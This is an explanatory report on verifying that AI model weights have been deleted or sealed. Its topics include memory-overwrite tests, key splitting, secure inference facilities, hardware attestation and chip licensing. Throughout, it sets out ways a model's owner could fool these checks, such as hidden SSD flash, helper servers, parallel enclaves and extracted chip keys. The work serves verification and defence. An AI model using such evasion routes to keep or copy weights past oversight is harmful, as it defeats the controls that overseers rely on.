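Amodo first calculated how long it would take to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory with one large graph. That much memory holds 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. The machine would have to compute 9.1 trillion labels, about 2,084 for every one it kept, because most are intermediate steps that it discards. At 40.9 million labels per second, this would take about 61 hours.

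A single graph of that size is far more secure than necessary, because γ only has to exceed *q*. Amodo therefore split the memory into chunks of about two megabytes, each with its own graph of 65,536 robust labels. The number of intermediate labels per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so the smaller graphs need only about a quarter as many. Splitting the memory also lets 32 processor threads fill different chunks at once, and the GPUs fill their own memory.

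Amodo measured these speeds on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips and scaled them up to a GB200 tray, one of the 18 servers in a rack of a newer Nvidia system. It estimated that wiping all the tray's working memory would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. This figure comes from a corrected version of the post, because the original calculation left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels. Nobody has yet reported wiping a complete GB200 tray this way.

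The operating system can also interfere with the test. Programs normally use "virtual" memory, and when real memory runs short, the operating system moves some of their data to disk. A program that appears to have filled the memory may have filled part of the disk instead. Amodo avoided this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, by building the erasing program into a stripped-down version of Linux. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of the computer's roughly 2,000 megabytes of memory and the whole accessible part of an attached drive. Mistakes about which memory to leave intact crashed the machine.

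Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo tested a one-terabyte solid-state drive advertised as writing at 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive slowed to between 70 and 180 megabytes per second after writing about 12 gigabytes, because only a small part of such a drive is fast. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

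How much the delay matters depends on the purpose. A developer deleting a model needs to wipe each machine only once and can wait a day. Amodo wanted a wipe that takes minutes because it had in mind repeated checks of working data centers, combined with network taps. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 percent of a server's time, while a daily 24-hour wipe would leave no time for work.

### How much stays unwiped

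Estimates of how much memory such a wipe leaves behind differ widely. In the post, samdorey expects less than one gibibyte of unwipeable memory in total, but one critic calculated that more than 100 terabytes in a rack would stay unwiped. These figures refer to different kinds of memory, so both could be right.

The gibibyte is the working memory that the operating system and drivers need during the test. Amodo hopes to reach that figure in future work with a minimal version of Linux. The critic counted spare flash memory inside the solid-state drives. A drive contains more flash than it reports to the computer, partly so that it can replace worn-out cells. Ordinary commands cannot reach the spare area, but a prover who rewrote the drive's internal software could hide data there and still answer every question about the visible part. The critic took Amodo's figure for unwipeable memory to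 apply to each device, which gives about 110 terabytes per rack. That reading is uncertain, but if it is correct, a rack that passed the test could still hold more than a hundred copies of a one-terabyte model.

The spare flash is therefore the main concern for a server with its drives still inside. Drives have "sanitize" commands that overwrite every physical location, according to *Is the Data Really Gone?*, a presentation from the storage-industry association SNIA. But the drive's own software carries out the command, and a verifier who distrusts the prover's hardware has no reason to believe the software did so. Destroying the key to an encrypted drive is quicker but leaves the same doubt about other copies.

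A developer that is deleting a model can avoid the problem by removing the drives and letting inspectors shred them, since drives cost little compared with AI chips. The 43-minute test then covers the remaining memory. For data centers that keep running, samdorey asks whether operators could keep storage separate from the servers, so that each wipe would involve only working memory.

If one gibibyte per tray is left unwiped, a cheat could split a one-terabyte model across about 930 trays, or 52 racks. The operating system needs the same space, so the model would take up more trays than this, but a large data center has many racks. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

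### Why inspectors have to wipe everything at once

Suppose a prover has two connected servers and inspectors wipe them one after the other. While they test server A, the weights sit on server B. When they move on to B, the prover copies the weights back to A. Both servers pass, even though the prover kept the model. The same trick works between two disks in one machine, so inspectors have to fill all the memory and storage before they query any of it.

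A cheat could also leave the weights in place, store the random numbers on a neighboring server, and fetch just one 32-byte label when a question arrives. A strict time limit could in principle rule this out. Reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast data-center network takes one or two microseconds, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper. On a well-tuned connection, the timing varies by at most a few hundred nanoseconds, so the difference should be detectable. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a timing probe on the network distinguished one server's memory from another's.

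The one-millisecond limit in Amodo's calculation stops a cheat from recomputing labels, but it is at least 500 times too long to stop the cheat from fetching them from a helper. Light can travel through 100 kilometers of optical fiber and back in a millisecond, so the helper could be in another city. Bursuc and colleagues assume that any accomplice is distant, which is reasonable for a sensor on a table but not for a data center with thousands of servers wired together.

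Inspectors therefore have to either fill all connected machines at the same time, so that none has room for another's data, or physically disconnect them, which Cankaya gives as the alternative to timing. Disconnection would also let them clear a large site in batches. They could disconnect a group of servers, wipe it, and keep it apart from the unwiped machines until the rest were done. Someone would have to make sure that nobody carried drives between the two groups.

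### Testing a chip that stays in use

A full wipe interrupts whatever the machine is doing. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried a less disruptive test that occupies most of a GPU's memory and leaves the rest for normal work. They assumed that a cheater might control both the GPU and its host computer.

Researchers placed a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the 80-gigabyte memory of an H100 GPU. At random moments within a two-minute window, the verifier sends fresh random numbers, and the GPU has to combine them with data from the block and return a hash. If the prover has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the data must cross a slower connection to reach the GPU. In 550 measurements, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory, which made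 the two cases easy to tell apart.

When Monfared and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, on the same GPU, part of the block spilled into main memory and the answers arrived noticeably late. Between questions, the test used almost no power and hardly slowed other work. The researchers also tried three kinds of puzzle that keep the processing units constantly busy. A language model running on the same chip slowed the puzzles enough to be detected from their timings. But these puzzles used much more power, and the hash-based and sequential ones noticeably slowed legitimate work.

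The memory test makes it hard to run a large model at full speed on one GPU, but it doesn't show that no weights are present. The 20 gigabytes left free on each chip are enough for a small model, and fifty such chips could together hold a one-terabyte model, with no room for working data. A prover could also pass the test by leaving the block in place and keeping the model in main memory, although the model would run much more slowly.

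Monfared and colleagues also acknowledge that another GPU of the same type could answer in place of the one under test. They give no rates for false alarms or missed cheating, and they describe their measurements as indicators rather than proofs. Their test therefore can't replace a full wipe for verifying deletion, but it might help check that declared chips are not secretly running something large.

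### What a pass is worth

If inspectors know how much memory a server has, remove its drives and unplug its cables, and the server then passes the overwrite test, they can be confident that it holds no usable copy of a large model at that moment. The test cannot detect a copy kept elsewhere, so even after 10,000 servers have passed, the verifier's estimate of the risk that such a copy exists should not change.

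Passing the test is stronger evidence of deletion at a site that inspectors have guarded since before training began, where they can wipe every server and destroy every drive. At any other site, the wipe removes the declared copies and clears any hidden ones from the chips the inspectors know about. A prover who still has a hidden copy would then have to bring the weights back in past the guards or find other chips to run them on.

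## Designs for sealing a model that is kept

An owner that may want its model back can seal the weights instead of deleting them. In a simple design, the owner encrypts the file, several parties each take a share of the key, and the encrypted file goes into a guarded vault on drives with no network connection. These are ordinary security measures, but engineers developed most of them to protect an owner's data from outsiders. Under an agreement, they must also prevent the owner from accessing the weights.

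### Encrypting the weights and splitting the key

Encryption scrambles the weights using a key, typically a random number 256 bits long. There are about 10⁷⁷ such numbers, so nobody can try them all. Someone who copies the scrambled file, or *ciphertext*, cannot recover the weights without the key, provided the encryption method stays unbroken for as long as the agreement lasts.

Anyone who held the whole key could open the seal alone, so the parties split it using *threshold secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five shares are enough to recover the key, while any two reveal nothing about it. The parties can therefore lose two shares and still recover the model, whereas if they simply cut the key into five pieces, losing one would make the model unrecoverable.

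The scheme relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. To share a secret *s*, a computer picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*),

where *p* is a prime number larger than any possible secret, and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. The five holders receive *f*(1) to *f*(5). The secret is *f*(0), which nobody receives.

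Take *p* = 17, *s* = 13, *a* = 10 and *b* = 2. The shares are then 8, 7, 10, 0 and 11. The first three holders can recover the secret by calculating

3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 24 − 21 + 10 = 13.

If only two holders combine their shares, they learn nothing about the secret, because all 17 possible values fit those shares equally well. Sharing a real key works the same way, but with a much larger prime.

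Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. Suppose the prover and the verifier hold two shares each and a neutral country holds the fifth. With a threshold of three, the prover needs only the neutral country's help to open the seal. A threshold of four gives the prover and the verifier a veto each, because any four shares include at least one from each of them. The higher threshold also makes the model easier to lose, because losing two shares is then enough to make the key unrecoverable.

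AI companies may soon use similar methods internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable states, requires two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on a model. It suggests splitting knowledge of a key as one way to enforce this. Under the standard, however, both people answer to the company that owns the model.

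### Checking that the sealed file is the right one and still there

To ensure that the prover hands over the real model, the parties have to test the file before they encrypt it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar problem in safety evaluations, where a country might submit a different model from the one it uses. They suggest checking that the code and weights under evaluation match those used in deployment or training. At a sealing, the parties could likewise compare fingerprints of the weights and check that the model gives the same answers as before to a set of old requests.

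The drives then go into containers with tamper-evident seals, so nobody can open and reclose them without leaving a visible trace. Cameras watch the vault between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras and inspections to make sure that declared AI chips stay in their data centers, and both methods would also work for drives. But Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones from rooms that store or process protected weights, because they could leak secrets. A vault built to their standard would need an exemption or cameras that watch only the door.

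On each visit, inspectors check that the ciphertext is intact. If they can connect their own computer to the drives, they can hash the whole file and compare the result with the fingerprint taken at the sealing. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. If the prover insists on using its own computer, the test is worthless, because that computer could store the old fingerprint and repeat it.

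In that case the inspectors need questions the prover cannot predict. At the sealing, a computer divides the file into, say, a million blocks of one megabyte and hashes each block to get a fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains, which is all the inspectors need to keep. On a visit they name random blocks, and the prover returns each block with the roughly 20 fingerprints that link it to the final one. If one percent of the file is missing or altered, checking 460 random blocks will expose this with 99 percent probability. Cankaya proposes the same sequence, with fingerprints first and random questions later, for records of what AI chips have computed.

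Passing the test shows that the ciphertext is still there, but it doesn't rule out copying. With monthly visits and no cameras, a prover might also remove the drives and go unnoticed for up to a month.

### Erasing a model by destroying its key

If a file exists only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes it unreadable even if the ciphertext is left in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this *cryptographic erase*. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It allows more types of key to be used and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

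*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025 draft) says the method typically takes a fraction of a second. By comparison, overwriting the drives in a large AI server could take a day. The draft also notes that the method may be the only workable way to erase data in cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical drives.

Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against erasing data by destroying its encryption key if anyone stored sensitive data on the device before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Every copy of the key must also be destroyed, including backups and copies held by third parties. A model in normal use would have trouble meeting these conditions because an AI company has to decrypt the weights to use them. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference explains that methods for computing on encrypted weights are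 still too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need. A model that has served customers has therefore existed in readable form on many machines.

Splitting the key can let the verifier make the sealed file permanently impossible to open without watching the prover or trusting its word, which an ordinary deletion does not allow. Suppose opening the file takes four of the five key shares and the verifier holds two. If the verifier destroys both in its own capital, only three remain, and nobody can ever open the file. If the threshold were three, the remaining shares would still be enough to open it.

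A rival's power to permanently destroy the model might also make the prover less honest. A government that could lose a model worth billions of dollars this way has a good reason to keep a spare copy.

### From a terabyte to 32 bytes

Once the weights are encrypted, the key must be guarded instead, and it is about 31 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte model. Its size makes it easier to guard, since it fits inside a single chip in a safe, but also much easier to steal. Someone could photograph the key, write it on a slip of paper or memorize it as a list of 24 words. Even a network link capped at ten kilobytes per second could transmit it in about three milliseconds.

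A thief would need both the key and the ciphertext, so storing them far apart helps. But if the prover generated the key on its own computer, the verifier cannot know who else has it. Showing that nobody kept a copy of the 32-byte key is no easier than showing that nobody kept a copy of the model.

The parties can avoid this by generating the key inside a device that they control jointly. Each side feeds in a random number, and the device combines the two into a key that neither side can predict. It then encrypts the weights and outputs the ciphertext, along with one share of the key for each holder. The parties then destroy the device while both watch. If the device worked as intended, nobody has ever seen the whole key, and a holder who wanted to cheat would have to collect enough shares from other holders to reconstruct it.

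The two sides would find it hard to agree on a device they both trust. Scher and Thiergart call for mutually trusted data centers, where rivals could jointly rerun each other's computations, but admit that these are "a tall order". A single-purpose encryption device should be easier to inspect than a data center, though each side would still worry about hidden transmitters and altered chips. They would also need a similar device to open the seal, perhaps one that releases the key only to an approved chip.

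Even a perfect device does nothing about copies made before the sealing, so the chance that a hidden copy exists stays where it was.

A new model is a better candidate for sealing if inspectors have guarded the site since before training. The joint device could then create the key before the first checkpoint, so that the training system never writes readable weights to a drive. This would meet Chandramouli and Hibbard's main condition. The weights would still be readable in the chips' memory during training, so inspectors would have to guard that memory and later wipe it.

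### A data center built around a protected model

A sealed model can still be used if the seal also covers the machines that run it. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities where a trained model would answer requests while protected from the most advanced state hackers.

The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts, so breaking into one does not automatically expose the weights in another. Data passes through *data diodes*, links that physically can carry it in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a sensor at the other. An attacker who sneaks a malicious request in through an incoming diode cannot use the same link to get the weights out.

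RAND would also formally verify critical components, including the protocols that connect the separate parts. This means proving mathematically that a design obeys its specification. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it doesn't show that the specification is right or that the factory built what the engineers designed.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) chose fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what people can bring in, and very few staff on site to protect an AI data center from a hostile state. Users have to accept delays and downtime as a result. They started with general-purpose designs and removed whatever was unnecessary, and they concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential.

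These restrictions would suit an agreement that allows a model only a few uses. Inspectors could check fixed software once and then confirm that nobody had changed it, and they would have few people and deliveries to search. RAND recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says they can be built today with proven technology. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps.

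A diode controls the direction of data but not the amount, and the model's answers still have to get out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore physically limit how fast data can leave their "weight enclaves", the isolated networks where machines can read the weights. Even hackers who took over every computer inside could not exceed this limit. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* similarly notes that a network cable's capacity limits the flow of data even when someone violates the security protocols.

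The limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A research group that needs 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at about four bytes each, could use a link that would take almost eight years to leak a terabyte. A commercial service that produces a million tokens per second needs a link that could leak the same amount in under three days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and summarizing results before they leave, which would help, but probably not enough for a service with millions of users.

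### Secure weight modules

A *secure weight module* would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case, which would shrink the guarded area from a building to a single device. Outsiders could only send requests and receive answers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks developing the module eighth in importance on a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials.

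In the proposed design, the weights are written once into a dedicated part of the chip's memory. Requests, intermediate results and answers use a separate part, and the fixed circuits between the two cannot carry weights out. The chip has no operating system and no general commands that an attacker could use to build a program that copies the weights. A separate monitor stops the chip if it attempts an invalid operation. Gekker and colleagues contrast this with today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas of ordinary chips, which rely on dozens of components and can expose the weights if any one of those components has a flaw.

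Nobody can buy such a module yet, and Gekker and colleagues think production is probably several years away. Banks and certificate authorities already use tamper-resistant devices to protect cryptographic keys, but these contain fairly simple chips. A weight module needs the computing power of a full AI chip, and Gekker and colleagues want the security features to slow that chip by less than about 10 percent. The case also has to withstand attacks by a state's laboratories, which the existing US standard for cryptographic devices does not explicitly cover. Leading firms estimate that developing this level of resistance will take 18 months to four years. A terabyte-sized model would probably also need many modules, with encrypted links between them.

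MIRI mentions the more radical option of building the weights permanently into the metal of a chip, which could then run only that model. But each model would need its own manufacturing process, and designs change too quickly for this to be practical at present.

Gekker and colleagues say that weight modules could support multilateral verification, because the hardware would enforce custody of the weights. Someone still has to generate and hold the keys that identify genuine modules and unlock the weights. In today's trusted execution environments, the hardware vendor does this by default. China is unlikely to accept an American chip maker in that role, so an agreement would need joint control of the keys too. A module also cannot stop people from training another model on the answers of the model it holds, which Gekker and colleagues consider an open problem.

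### How well companies protect weights now

Most of this work uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against organized cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the level 5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques years ahead of public research.

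The leading companies are far from that level. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers.

The task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its March 2026 version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Other standards are in development. For a July workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a security framework from CAISI, the US government's center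 for AI standards.

Drives in a vault are easier to protect than a model in daily use, because hackers cannot reach them over a network. A thief would have to get into the building or recruit someone who works there. But if spies stole the weights before they were sealed, the owner and the verifier might both be unaware of it.

### Protecting the weights from their owner

The security levels measure how well a company protects its model from others. A company could reach level 5 and still copy the weights whenever its authorized staff agreed to. The insiders that Thiergart and colleagues consider are employees or AI systems that act against the company. The company's own security chief certifies its buildings. Anthropic's white paper similarly covers protecting a model's owner from customers and the firm hosting the model, so it had no need to address threats from the owner.

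An agreement has to treat the owner as the main suspect, and the owner controls the building and the guards and has as much time with the hardware as it wants. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their confidential-computing features will withstand physical attacks. Such an attack, though difficult for a remote thief, may be the owner's easiest method.

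The equipment that protects a model from thieves can also seal it against its owner if the verifier shares control of it. The verifier would have to hold some of the key shares, help certify the building, and put its own seals on the devices that limit outgoing data. Tamper alarms would have to be designed so that the owner could not secretly reset them. Scher and Thiergart discuss enclosures that destroy a chip when they detect tampering, which would work against an owner as well as a thief.

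Measures against spies can also hinder inspectors. Level 5 buildings have shielding and special power equipment to stop outsiders from learning what the computers are doing from their electrical signals. Inspectors who want to detect secret training from power use would therefore need a meter inside the building. They would also be foreign officials, perhaps with links to an intelligence service, working in rooms that Thiergart and colleagues allow only the most thoroughly vetted staff to enter unescorted.

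After the weights are sealed, the owner still knows how to train the model again. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues propose separate security levels for such knowledge. The strictest could require isolated facilities and limits on employees' travel, but these measures too are meant to stop theft. To prevent the owner from using what it knows, an agreement would have to rely on monitoring new training runs.

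Strong protection against outsiders helps the verifier somewhat, because a company that has strictly limited the data leaving its building since training began has had fewer chances to make spare copies. Inspectors can also check its records of what left.

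## Hardware attestation: what a chip can vouch for

Inspectors can use guards and limits on outgoing data to learn what leaves a data center, but not what the chips inside are computing. Many recent chips can provide some of that information through *attestation*, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it has started. It signs with a secret key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who do not want to trust the companies' staff. Under an agreement, inspectors could use it to check that a data center runs only approved models.

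### How a chip proves what it has started

Attestation usually covers a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that isolates code and data from all other software on the machine, including the owner's. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft by Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), describes how attestation works for an encrypted AI model on a rented cloud server.

The process begins at the factory, where the maker gives each chip its own secret key. A computer loads its software in stages, from a small built-in program through the operating system to the application. Before each stage starts, the machine hashes it and adds the result to a running record called the *measurement*:

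*M*(new) = *H*(*M*(old) ‖ *H*(next program)).

As before, *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing one character in any stage changes the final measurement. Later software can add to the record but cannot rewrite it.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed report containing both the number and the measurement. Without the number, the owner could save a good report and replay it after switching to other software.

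A valid signature shows only that some key signed the report, so the verifier also checks a chain of certificates. The maker's master key certifies the chip's key, which certifies the key that signed the report. The verifier then compares the measurement with a list of approved values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the main processor and the GPU both provide evidence tied to the same random number. The verifier rejects the evidence if it is stale, the firmware is unexpected, or someone has turned off a security feature.

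A match shows that the machine started a known program, but not that the program is harmless. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the approved program. The measurement also has to cover every setting that affects what the program does. A MIRI fellow's note on trusted execution environments, which is not an official MIRI position, suggests that gaps in this coverage may be the most likely way for attestation to fail. A cheat can exploit such a gap without breaking any cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed the same weakness when it audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service.

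### Tying an output to a model

A measurement of the software may leave out the weights, because a computer treats them as data. The approved program can therefore hash the weights as it loads them and refuse any model that is not on the list. It can then put the hash in the signed report, which has a field for information supplied by the software. Bartock and colleagues use this field for a public key that the program has just created.

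Combining the two ideas ties each output to a model. Inside the protected area, the program creates a signing key *K*, and the chip's report links *K* to the hash of the weights. For every request, the program then issues

*C* = Sign*K*(*H*(*W*) ‖ *H*(*x*) ‖ *H*(*y*)),

where *W* is the weights, *x* the input and *y* the output. An inspector who later obtains the input and output can check that they match the certificate and that the approved model was used. The weights stay secret, because the inspector needs only their hash.

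Baker and colleagues call such records *workload certificates* and note that developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. Sharif has submitted a draft of a similar format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but the draft has no official standing. Under the draft, a developer signs the hash of a model's weights, and each output carries the model's signed identity. Compressing a model by rounding its weights changes the hash, so a list of approved models needs a separate entry for each compressed version.

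Certificates require less computation than purely mathematical evidence. The MIRI note says that a zero-knowledge proof of which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. But a certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. For example, if the program hashes the weights too early while loading them, the owner may be able to alter them afterwards.

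A cheater could also load the approved weights, let the program hash them, and then run forbidden weights disguised as a customer's data instead. Baker and colleagues therefore want the system software to check that the numbers declared as weights are used as weights, perhaps by tracking how data moves through the machine. They list this as an open research problem.

A prover might also run a thousand forbidden requests and discard the certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a count of the certificates it issues, one that can only go up, for example by burning tiny fuses. If the count is 5,000 and the prover hands over 4,000 certificates, the inspectors know that 1,000 are missing.

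Even a complete set of certificates from one protected program doesn't cover everything the chip runs. A server can run several isolated programs at once, and none can see the others. The MIRI note calls this a "gaping hole", because the owner could start a second program that issues no certificates. In its example, the owner of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, diverts one percent of the capacity. That share would perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in roughly 100 days. If it consisted of 100 whole chips, each with the memory of an H100, it could instead run six copies of a finished one-terabyte model from the first day.

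### Releasing the key only to approved machines

Attestation can also control who can use a model. The developer encrypts the weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose report matches the approved values. Bartock and colleagues built a prototype that does this for a small model analyzing health data.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal for larger models. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own servers. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. The developer and the custodian that runs the key service both sign it.

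*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a customer's machine gets a model's key. The machine requests the key from a service and receives a single-use challenge. It replies with an attestation report that covers the challenge, the measurement of its software and a temporary public key. The service checks the report and encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can read it. A cheat who forwarded a report from someone else's approved machine would receive a key they couldn't decrypt.

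Permission also expires, so the customer's program must renew it at set intervals or stop serving the model and wipe the key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique.

The public demonstration shows only that the rules work as written. The key service and the customer's program run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The service released the key when Siddique supplied an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. The 91 accompanying tests passed, but they use synthetic certificates and leave out the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an Nvidia H100 and servers with AMD and Intel processors.

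Because the manifest protects a developer from its customers, the parties to an agreement would have to adapt it to protect the weights from the developer. They could encrypt the model at a joint sealing and split control of the key, so that neither side alone could approve a machine. The owner could then use the model for permitted purposes without ever holding the key.

A mistake in releasing the key is also hard to undo. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that if an approved program has a function for exporting weights, attestation will not remove it. An owner who got the weights out of one approved machine would have them for good, even if permission was not renewed.

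### Chips that refuse unapproved work

A *compliance-locked* chip would prevent violations, whereas certificates only record them. In the version Baker and colleagues outline, each AI chip slows down drastically unless its license is regularly renewed. The verifier renews the license only after receiving certificates that show permitted work. A chip in a secret data center would soon become useless, even if inspectors never found the building.

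*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several ways to lock a chip that has no valid license. One design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut down the circuits around it when its license runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than one percent of an H100. Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to one percent of its normal speed.

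A government that can refuse to renew licenses can also shut down a rival's AI industry. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. Baker and colleagues describe a milder option, in which the prover's own chips grant the licenses and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would learn which chips were in use but could not turn them off.

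The best-known plan for adding such controls is FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". An early version appeared in the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip. Both would sit inside a tamper-resistant case. The design would be open source, so that anyone could look for hidden functions.

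In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple explain why the processor should sit directly in the path of the AI chip's data, where it could check the data without trusting the rest of the machine. If the case detected tampering, it would wipe its secrets and disable the chip. Engineers could build the processor into new chips or add it to existing ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers both approaches, including repurposing a server's network card.

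FlexHEG is still at the research stage. Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. Baker and colleagues count only $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. In April 2026, Ansari rated how far the various hardware methods are from use in a treaty.

| Method | Ansari's rating |
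|---|---|
| Licensing and attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | Requires research; no working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Requires research; no working prototype |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research; no working prototype |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

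Ansari cites an estimate that the missing hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A program that started today would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

### An owner with the machine in hand

Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated the protections of commercial trusted execution environments. AMD, whose server processors include such an environment, said in its October 2025 bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* that it planned no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer to a separate report from another group. But in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offered extra protection against a third attack,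 although this one also required physical access and fell outside the product's stated scope.

AMD's position makes sense for its usual customers. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators, and the cloud company's locks and cameras keep most people away from the hardware. But under an agreement, the party being checked owns the hardware and can take a server to a laboratory for a month.

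Some chip makers are starting to add physical protection. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reported that AMD was building it into the silicon of Versal, a line of reprogrammable chips. The report does not concern the accelerators that run large AI models.

An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false reports that look genuine. The owner could then impersonate an approved machine, obtain the model's decryption key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. As Pogorelec notes of the Weight Custody Manifest, a valid signature cannot show whether the chip's key is still inside the chip.

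Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. This standard is suitable against a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects not to be caught. Baker and colleagues likewise accept chips that reveal tampering but don't prevent it, provided inspectors examine a random sample.

Inspecting a sample of chips can catch a cheat who has to tamper with thousands of them, but stealing a model's key might take only one altered machine. To have a 90 percent chance of finding that machine, inspectors would have to examine 90 percent of all the machines. Cameras and seals on every server that can receive the key would therefore help more than occasional inspections.

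### A rival that distrusts the maker

Attestation also requires the verifier to trust the company that made the chip. Anyone who controls the maker's master key can certify a false chip key and use it to sign reports about software that no chip ever ran. The MIRI note calls this need for trust the hardest part of the technology to accept. A few companies, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, hold these master keys.

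Suppose the United States and China agree to check each other's data centers, and the American ones use Nvidia chips and the Chinese ones Huawei chips. Each verifier then depends on a company controlled by the government it is checking. If China used Nvidia chips instead, the United States would have more reason to trust the chips' reports, but China would have to worry that the chips contained a hidden way to spy on its data centers or shut them down.

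Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could cancel the maker's right to approve system software and give it to a chosen verifier. The parties would also have to make sure that the hardware contained no hidden functions. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan them with electron microscopes and compare the circuits with a disclosed design. Chipmakers already use similar methods to investigate failures, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Experts would also have to search the design for backdoors, and the maker may not want to disclose it to a foreign government.

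Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies in 2024. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent features of the circuits and may require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The problem is smaller for a government that regulates its own companies. An American regulator can require Nvidia to protect its keys and can punish it for signing false reports. The regulator's main concern is then that the AI company, which has physical access to the machines, could tamper with them. Inspectors can address this with seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

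### The case for using it anyway

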